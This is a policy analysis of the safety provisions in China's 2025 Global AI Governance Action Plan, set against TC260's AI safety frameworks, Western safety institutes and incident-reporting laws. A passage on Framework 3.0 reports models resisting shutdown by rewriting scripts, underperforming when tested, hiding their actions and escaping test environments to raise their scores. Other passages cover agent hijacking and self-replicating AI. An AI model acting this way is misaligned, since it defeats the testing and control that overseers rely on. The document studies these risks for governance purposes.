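# The safety provisions of China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

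## What does the plan say about safety, and what kind of commitment is it?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is a list of 13 proposals for how the world should develop artificial intelligence and manage its risks. The World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai that is also a diplomatic meeting, published it on 26 July 2025. Most of the points concern development, such as electricity and data centres, shared datasets, open-source software, and AI in factories, hospitals and schools. Point 10, "Advancing the governance of AI safety", is the one about safety. Its six sentences cover risk assessment, testing, data security, research, the tracing of AI services and international cooperation.

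In the official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), the conference calls on "all parties" to act. The first point shows that this covers governments, international organizations, companies, research institutions, civic groups and individual citizens. Six principles precede the points, and safety comes fourth, after AI for good, national sovereignty and development. The state newspaper China Daily (2025) placed the development principle at the centre of the six.

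### A conference document

The Action Plan is an appeal and creates no legal duty for anyone. States must consent to a treaty, usually by signing and ratifying it, and no state has signed the plan. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council and its ministries issue lower-ranking regulations. None of these bodies issued the plan.

Some Chinese accounts present the plan as a joint international effort. China Daily described it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", and the Tsinghua University professor Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote that it was released jointly with international partners but named none. China did host a ministerial meeting at the conference with more than 30 other countries and international organizations. The meeting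 had no immediate outputs, according to *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization that took part in the conference. There is therefore little evidence that other governments agreed to the plan.

The Chinese government publicly backs the plan. Premier Li Qiang announced it, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by the American standards body ANSI. Four days later, China's representative at the UN sent a letter bringing it to the Secretary-General's attention. The Spanish edition of the letter, the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), has a General Assembly document number, which means that the UN circulated the letter but doesn't imply that member states voted on it. In November 2025, China submitted the full text again, in Chinese and English, to a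 UN commission on science and technology. The comparisons below rely on the resulting file, UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), which is the most convenient source for both versions.

Concordia AI thought the plan's practical effect was uncertain because the conference had issued it, not the central government directly. That seems right. The Action Plan is a fairly well-publicized Chinese diplomatic position, but it contains no instruction to any Chinese ministry. The government can issue such documents in its own name. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reported that, at the same conference a year later, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments jointly issued a different plan on AI cooperation.

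### What it inherits from 2023

The Action Plan grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China released in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on its overseas infrastructure programme (Liu and Xu, 2025, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*). Xi Jinping put his name to the Initiative. At the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu still called it the blueprint for global AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Liang counts 11 proposals in the Initiative and describes the Action Plan as the step from initiative to action.

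On safety, that step is smaller than it sounds. One of the 2023 proposals already called for a testing system based on risk levels, stricter management for riskier systems, and rapid response. It also asked developers to make AI more explainable, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The Shanghai Declaration, which the 2024 conference issued, repeated the calls for a testing system and traceability. Point 10 includes most of this material. It mainly adds the exchange of information about threats, standards for secure development, and the security of training data.

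The wording on tiered management became weaker between the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan, while the wording on testing became stronger. The Initiative proposed to "carry out" tiered management, but the Action Plan proposes only to "explore" it (*tansuo*, 探索). On testing, the Initiative proposed promoting the establishment of a system, and the Action Plan proposes building one. Neither change is enough to show a shift in policy, but the first counts against reading the Action Plan as simply a firmer version of the Initiative.

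### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears throughout the plan, is difficult to translate because it means both safety and security. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the word does not clearly distinguish the extreme risks that "AI safety" brings to mind internationally from a much broader set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content.

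*Anquan* appears seven times in the Chinese text of Point 10, including the heading. The official translators translated it as "safety" four times and as "security" or "secure" three times. Their choices are reasonable, but other translators made different ones. In Point 8, the official English refers to standards for "security, industry and ethics", but Concordia AI translates the first term as "safety". In Point 5, the official "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities are "technical security guidelines" in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

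Different kinds of work would count as carrying out Point 10. A laboratory that tests whether a model helps people build biological weapons is working on *anquan*, and so is a company that checks whether its chatbot produces political content that the authorities forbid. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of such content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Point 10 does not give either kind of work priority.

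### Point 10, sentence by sentence

Almost every English sentence of the point begins "We need to". The translators added the "we"; the Chinese sentences have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese official prose. English readers may therefore think a group of states is accepting the tasks, but the original lists them without assigning them to anyone.

**Assessment and a shared framework.** The plan's safety provisions begin with timely risk assessment, matching prevention and response measures, and a "widely recognized" framework for safety governance. The Chinese word for assessment is *yanpan* (研判), roughly "study and judge", which means that officials or experts look at a situation and decide how serious it is. It doesn't imply that anyone runs tests on a model. The English version also makes the framework the purpose of the other two tasks ("to establish"), whereas the Chinese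 lists it as a third task. The Chinese phrase translated as "widely recognized" means "having broad consensus", and the official translation of the 2023 Initiative rendered it as "based on broad consensus". The difference is small, but countries can recognize a framework that one of them wrote alone, whereas a consensus suggests that they worked it out together.

**Tiers, testing, information and emergencies.** The second sentence contains most of the specific measures. Tiered management means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and applying stricter requirements to the higher levels, so a medical system might need checks that a photo filter doesn't. The sentence also includes a system for testing and evaluating risks, and here the Chinese (*ceshi pinggu*, 测试评估) does refer to tests. The last part is more specific in Chinese than in English. The official English version promotes "the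 sharing of information" and the development of emergency response, while the original refers to *mechanisms* (*jizhi*, 机制) for sharing *threat information* and for handling emergencies. Threat information is a cybersecurity term for details of attacks and weaknesses, which organizations share so that others can prepare. A mechanism implies standing arrangements, such as agreed contacts and procedures, which are more ambitious than occasional exchanges of information. Concordia AI goes further and describes a global framework for sharing. This is an interpretation, because the sentence doesn't specify who would share with whom, but it is a natural one for a global plan.

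The third sentence is about better standards for data security and personal information, and tighter management of data when developers collect training material and during "model generation". That last phrase is a literal translation of the Chinese, and in both languages it could mean either the making of a model or the output it generates.

**Research and secure development.** The plan then calls for more spending on technical research and development, for secure development standards (rules for building software with fewer weaknesses), and for AI that is more interpretable, transparent and safe. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system behaves as it does. Concordia AI takes the spending to be for research on these qualities specifically. The end of the plan's sentence supports that reading, but its opening words would cover any technical research. In 2023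 China assigned the work on explainability to "R&D entities", meaning developers, but the 2025 plan no longer does so.

**Traceability** is the ability to identify which AI system or service produced an output or was used for an act. The official English text refers to "traceability management systems", where "systems" translates the Chinese *zhidu* (制度), meaning a set of rules or an institution rather than software. The plan therefore proposes only to "explore" a regime under which services must be traceable. The stated aim is to prevent misuse and abuse, but tracing mostly works after the fact, by helping investigators find a source, and prevents misuse only so far as people expect to be caught. The provision also refers to AI *services*, such as chatbots, whose operators can keep records of use. Nobody keeps such records for a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home, and Point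 5 of the plan encourages the open release of AI technology.

The point ends with support for open platforms where countries can share best practices, and for international cooperation on AI safety governance. The verb here, "advocate" (*tichang*, 提倡), is the mildest of those used. The plan gives no detail about what such a platform would be or who would run it.

### What is missing

Point 10 names no responsible body and sets no deadline beyond the word "timely". It proposes tiers without a threshold, so a reader can't tell whether computing power, abilities or number of users would put a system in a higher one. It also offers no way for one country to verify what another has done. Concordia AI similarly complained that the plan as a whole has no public implementing body and no clear mechanism.

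Some of these gaps are due to the type of document. A conference in Shanghai can't appoint regulators in other countries, and a text that covers 13 subjects in a few pages won't define risk thresholds. But some of the missing content would have taken only a few words. The safety point doesn't mention frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), catastrophic risk, or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The 2023 Initiative addressed loss of control in a single clause about AI always remaining under human control. In the Action Plan, only the preamble comes close, with the words "controllability" and "safety and controllability" (Sinocism translates the second as "security and control").

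A smaller omission is visible only in the Chinese text. The Initiative warned against malicious use (*eyong*, 恶用) by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups, and the Shanghai Declaration listed misuse, abuse and malicious use. Point 10 lists only misuse and abuse, and doesn't mention terrorists or criminals. "Abuse" is broad enough to cover deliberate harm, so the omission may matter little, but it is another example of the 2025 wording being blander than that of the earlier documents.

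The drafters almost certainly knew about the larger risks. Concordia AI reports that Li Qiang said in his opening speech that humanity should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo in April, warned the conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict and control. In the same week, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Shanghai signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement warning that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and calling for red lines that outsiders can verify. Point 10 includes neither the warning nor the red lines. One plausible reason is that the drafters wanted a text no government would object to, particularly in developing countries more interested in access to AI than in its extreme risks. The standards committee TC260 does discuss those risks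 in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding domestic document, so the omission does not mean that Chinese institutions ignore them.

### Safety in the other points

Several other points also address safety, and two of them, Points 9 and 12, are more specific than anything in Point 10. The plan also briefly calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities (Point 5) and the protection of privacy and data security (Point 6), and encourages AI companies from different countries to cooperate on ethics and safety in particular fields (Point 13).

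Point 8, on technical standards, supports dialogue between national standards bodies and work through the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. These three organizations are the most likely to turn a "widely recognized" framework into a form engineers could use, though the plan doesn't make that connection.

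In Point 9, the Action Plan calls on public bodies to lead in using AI in services such as healthcare, education and transport, and to assess the safety of those systems regularly. This is the closest the plan comes to an ordinary duty, because it specifies who should assess what and, loosely, how often. But it sets no standard for the systems to meet, and it leaves out private companies, which build the most capable models.

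Point 11 of the plan makes the United Nations the main channel for global AI governance and supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel and an intergovernmental dialogue. The plan thus favours discussing safety in a forum where every state has a seat, rather than in smaller groups of leading AI countries.

The most concrete idea is easy to miss because it is in Point 12, which is about helping developing countries build up their own AI. The Action Plan lists platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments among the things that leading AI countries could do, along with joint laboratories and training courses. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an assessment made in another, so a developer doesn't have to repeat it in every market. The Chinese text calls these assessments *ceping* (测评), meaning testing and evaluation, which ties the idea to the testing system in Point 10.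 Concordia AI presents the two as one proposal, but the Action Plan lists them separately, with no cross-reference. To accept a foreign test result, a government has to trust the laboratory, know what it measured and agree on what counts as a pass. The Action Plan doesn't include the common tests or pass marks this would require.

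## How does China's own safety framework fill in the plan's general terms?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (the TC260 Framework), released in China ten months before the Action Plan, contains a longer version of almost every phrase in Point 10. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published it. TC260 writes technical standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Like the Action Plan, the Framework is non-binding, but it is far more detailed. TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, during the national Cybersecurity Week.

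The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Action Plan also grew out of. The framework sets out a few principles, then lists risks and the technical countermeasures for each. Ten governance measures follow, many of them tasks for the authorities, and then guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

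### The wording side by side

Both columns of quotations use official English, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for Point 10 and from TC260 for the Framework.

| Subject | Point 10 (July 2025) | TC260 Framework 1.0 (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers and testing | "explore categorized and tiered management approaches"; build a system for testing and evaluating risks | 5.1: "implement a tiered and category-based management"; set up testing "based on AI risk levels" |
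| Information and emergencies | share information and develop "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" | 5.7: "share information, and emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" |
| Data | improve "data security and personal information protection standards" | 5.3: improve "AI data security and personal information protection regulations" |
| Secure development | "implement secure development standards" | 4.1.1: "Secure development standards should be established and implemented" |
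| Explainability | "enhance the interpretability, transparency, and safety of AI" | 5.6: "advance research on AI explainability", including transparency |
| Traceability | "explore traceability management systems for AI services" | 5.2: "develop a traceability management system for AI services" |
| Open platforms | "advocate for the establishment of open platforms to share best practices" | 1.4: "We advocate establishing open platforms", with best practices "shared worldwide" |

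The phrase about emergencies even has the same mistake in English, "response of" instead of "response to". Two translators working independently would be unlikely to both make it.

Point 10's wording most likely comes from the TC260 Framework or from a common stock of official phrases. Its main additions to the 2023 Initiative, such as secure development standards, all appear in version 1.0 of the Framework. The similarities on tiers, testing and traceability are weaker evidence, because both texts could have taken these from the Initiative. The connection is an inference from the wording, since the Action Plan doesn't mention TC260 and the official announcements of the Framework's later versions don't mention the plan.

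Version 1.0 of the framework shows what Chinese officials had in mind when they used the plan's terms. Traceability, for example, involves digital certificates that identify AI systems serving the public, and labels on AI output. Some labels are explicit, meaning that users can see them, and others are implicit, or hidden in the file. TC260 wants secure development standards to remove both security flaws and discriminatory tendencies from models.

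The Framework is also more practical about testing. It advises developers to test their systems regularly, set the aims and scope beforehand, build test data that covers many uses, and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. They may combine manual and automated tests. But TC260 sets no pass mark, so a developer could follow all this advice and still release a system that did badly on the tests.

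### What Point 10 leaves out

Five of the seven matches are with the headings of governance measures in version 1.0. TC260 explains who should do what in the text under those headings, but the Action Plan includes little of that text.

Under measure 5.1, the authorities would register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries, and require them to have safety protections at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, but this measure is the closest that version 1.0 comes to special rules for the most capable systems. Point 10 of the plan has only the tiers. Chinese regulators don't seem to object to registration as such. China Briefing (2026), a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, counts more than 700 generative AI models registered with the CAC by the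 end of 2025.

In the emergency system described in measure 5.7, the authorities would track vulnerabilities and incidents, set up a reporting mechanism with developers and service providers, write emergency plans and hold drills. The guidelines in section 6.2 also ask service providers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the "competent authorities". Point 10 mentions emergency response but includes none of these details.

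Some of the cuts make sense in a global document, because no world authority exists to take companies' incident reports and many governments would resist an international register of AI systems. It is harder to explain why the plan omits drills, since countries could hold joint drills without giving up any authority. The plan's "explore" is also weaker than TC260's "implement" and "develop".

Version 1.0 also covers the extreme risks that Point 10 omits. These include AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The framework's table of risks and remedies lists only one technical remedy for uncontrollable AI, which is emergency controls in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure.

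### Version 2.0 adds levels of risk

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, led the drafting, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The companies in the framework's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei.

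The new version sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data or a model that attackers can trick. Application risks come from the way people use it, for instance to automate cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects of mass adoption on society and the environment, including lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, points out in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that this last class was new. Version 1.0, published in 2024, has only the first two classes and puts changes in employment under "ethical risks", although Geopolitechs attributes all three to it.

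The more important change for Point 10 is the grading of risks. Version 1.0 proposed to grade AI systems but named no levels. Version 2.0 has five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- **the application scenario**, or what the system is for and where people use it
- **the level of intelligence**, or how capable it is
- **the scale of application**, or how widely people use it

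This partly explains what would put a system in a higher tier, though computing power is not one of the factors. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it.

Version 2.0 of the framework acknowledges that AI systems may give extremists access to dangerous knowledge about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. One remedy it proposes is to keep sensitive material about weapons out of the training data. That advice was already in version 1.0, and it doesn't address the retrieval problem, because a system can look up a document that was never in its training data.

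The treatment of loss of control is a clearer improvement. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts this risk first and calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes badly wrong. Both are sensible, but a circuit breaker only works if someone notices the problem in time and the system cannot get around the switch. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0.

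Version 2.0 also acknowledges the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A defect in one can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can retrain it. Yet the countermeasure, as Sheehan and Singer complain, is just better assessment of how flaws spread, which does little about deliberate misuse.

### Version 3.0 turns to agents and self-improvement

The current text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which appeared on 14 September 2026. The drafting bodies included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

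The preface to AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models optimize their own learning and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework's principles call for research into commonly agreed rules on catastrophic risks. They also add threats to human survival to the dangers that require timely action, which in version 1.0 were threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

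The concern has become more concrete since 2024. Version 1.0 treated uncontrollable AI as something that might happen "in the future". Version 3.0 lists unexpected model behaviour among the inherent risks and devotes a box to reported cases, without naming the models. Some models disabled or rewrote the scripts meant to shut them down. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 rightly concludes that such behaviour threatens the tests themselves. The kind of testing system Point 10 proposes is much less informative if the model can tell when it is being tested.

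Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, get the most new material. The drafters describe four places where an agent can go wrong:

- **Permissions.** An agent may have more access than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- **Planning.** It may misunderstand what the user wants, or someone may hijack its goal.
- **Tools.** The software it calls on may be faulty or deliberately poisoned.
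- **Memory.** Stored information may be false, planted by an attacker or open to theft.

An agent pursuing a legitimate task may also launch a cyberattack that nobody asked for. Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese edition, three times the length of Appendix 1, which covers risk grading. The grading is still based on the scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use.

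Another addition is the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out new technology under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. (Version 1.0 used "sandbox" only for a simulated environment in which developers test a model.) The principles present the sandbox as a way to leave room for innovation while keeping risks under control. It suits products whose failures are small and reversible, but it would be a poor way to learn about the catastrophic risks in the same document, because even the first mistake may cause irreversible harm.

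Version 3.0 also links two ideas that Point 10 mentions only in general terms, the open platforms and the shared safety framework. TC260 now wants to use the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body China proposed alongside the Action Plan, as such a platform. It also hopes for an early global governance framework "with broad consensus", the same Chinese phrase as in Point 10.

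The drafters have been more specific in interviews about how testing and information sharing should work. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Tang Ning, an industry representative, proposes that trade associations pass incident notices and other useful knowledge to AI users and security firms. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, says China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. The last gap is serious because guardrails stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

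### From guidance to standards

China puts the Framework into practice mainly through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by that October. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States has done with its voluntary framework for AI risk.

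Not every TC260 standard comes from the Framework. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The two agencies issued it only seven months after version 1.0 of the Framework, so drafting probably began before the Framework was released.

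Risk grading is the clearest example of one document building on another. Version 1.0 of the framework introduced the idea, and version 2.0 added the five levels. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard, and on 15 July 2026 it published a draft for comment. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but the year is probably a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication.

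Under the draft, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, its task and its degree of capability and autonomy. The task might be generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. The developer or operator then judges how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and assigns one of five levels. If more than one level applies, the strictest prevails.

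Suppose a hospital wants to grade a program that advises nurses which patients to treat first. The setting is healthcare, and the task is decision support, because a nurse makes the final choice. Suppose also that the hospital judges a leak of patient records to be a "general" risk, the second of the five levels, and bad advice that delays urgent treatment to be a "major" one, the fourth. The program as a whole would then be "major", and better protection of the records wouldn't lower its grade. The hospital would have to make bad advice rarer or less harmful, perhaps by having a doctor check it. If the program began to assign patients to treatment by itself, its task would become autonomous control, and the hospital would have to grade it again.

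The draft differs from the Framework in one of its three dimensions of classification, using the type of task instead of scale of use. Scale may still matter indirectly, since a failure that affects millions of people is more severe. A larger limitation is that the standard is for AI *applications*. It suits the hospital program better than it suits a powerful general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use, when a developer might first want to know whether the model is dangerous.

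The draft also sets out levels but does not say what must happen at each one, so the stricter requirements that tiered management implies are still to come. Some may appear in the documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, for which TC260 began recruiting drafters in July 2026. Two broader guides already exist, one from January 2026 on the security of AI applications and one from May on ethics, for which TC260 (2026) has published an official interpretation.

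Standards of this type are normally recommendations, so a company can ignore one without breaking the law. But regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, according to China Briefing, and state-owned enterprises may require their suppliers to follow them. The law professor Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the Framework is also not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Fines under one of the binding laws, China's personal information law, can reach 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or five percent of the previous year's turnover.

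## How does this differ from the way Western safety institutes work?

The testing system that Point 10 proposes has a Western parallel in the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. The UK and US institutes know a lot about the models but can't give orders to their developers. In China, by contrast, companies must register most public chatbots with the CAC before launch, so the regulator can keep one off the market, but no single body has the job of testing the most capable models for severe risks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", and Washington has a similar problem.

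### Testing by invitation

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, and studies how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it could copy itself, manipulate people or evade control. The institute started in the technology department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

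Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In his written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that "security" better reflected what the team had always worked on, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. He added that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so both names could use it.

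The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump wants people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

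The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US, has a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But it also assesses the AI systems of US adversaries and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These additional roles would make it an awkward partner in negotiating the "widely recognized" framework that Point 10 calls for.

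Both institutes depend on the companies' consent. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). A presidential order in June began a voluntary, classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. In September, technology executives signed a framework for regulating themselves, as Leong reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026).

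Companies give the British institute access to new models voluntarily, and that access was interrupted in September. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners on 1 September without first submitting it to the institute, although similar US organizations had received access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House then asked developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Britain's AI minister had defended the voluntary system in August but had not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing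 Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### What the testers publish

Many of the models in CAISI's published evaluations are Chinese. The centre doesn't need special access to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier.

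In a broader comparison, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another recent Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such results help governments estimate how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

UK AISI and CAISI also work together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated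 network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected systems.

Neither institute can block a release, whatever it finds. The institutes can warn the developer and other parts of government, and they publish some results that name the model. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement, so a developer could in principle lose some government business after a poor result. Point 10 does not specify what should happen after a test, so a country could build the testing system it describes and keep every result secret.

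### The EU's AI Office is a regulator

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, mainly enforces the EU AI Act, although it is often listed as a safety institute. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while Point 10 has no such threshold.

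Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The AI Office's powers are therefore more like the CAC's than the British institute's, but the two regulators apply different criteria. The CAC's registration system is for services that reach the public, so it covers a mediocre chatbot but not a powerful model that a company uses only in-house. The EU's strictest duties depend on what a model can do, but they can also miss models used only in-house because they apply mainly to models that a developer has put on the European market.

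### China's counterpart mostly represents it abroad

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the British and American safety institutes.

CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it as a research network, which is more accurate than "association". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Most members already did some of the same kind of work as safety institutes, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of such bodies. According to Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance (AIIG), Tsinghua professor Xue Lan told a CnAISDA meeting that the network brings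 together China's expertise to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

CnAISDA's stated tasks include researching how to evaluate the safety of frontier AI and promoting safety standards. There is little sign that it tests models itself, though some of its members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, although an official at China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. When the Communist Party called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024, many observers expected a testing body, but AI Frontiers concluded that China had so far created "more of an engagement platform". Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO, the world AI body China has proposed, would replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for engagement abroad.

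China is also not a member of the international network of safety institutes, which was formed in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2025. NIST lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented CnAISDA partly as a bid for a seat.

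China's absence from the network matters for the Action Plan's idea of mutual recognition. Members meet to agree on good practice in evaluation, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, and have run joint tests. If China wants other countries to accept its test results, it will have to take part in this work or persuade them to adopt different methods.

### Who must report an incident?

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a US government workshop in May 2026, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange between companies, researchers and governments, so that all of them can learn from it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a particular authority that something serious has happened. Point 10 calls for information sharing and emergency response but doesn't mention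 incident reporting, which is the part that Western legislators have turned into law.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", mostly one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Frontier developers to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
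| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death or major damage to infrastructure | Developers of the most capable models to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Harm to networks or data above a set level of severity | The operator of the affected network to the authorities | Generally one to four hours |

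New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Chinese rules have by far the shortest deadlines, but they are ordinary cybersecurity rules with no special category for AI. A company whose AI service suffers a serious attack would have to report it. The rules would probably not apply if a model behaved dangerously in a laboratory without harming any network or data.

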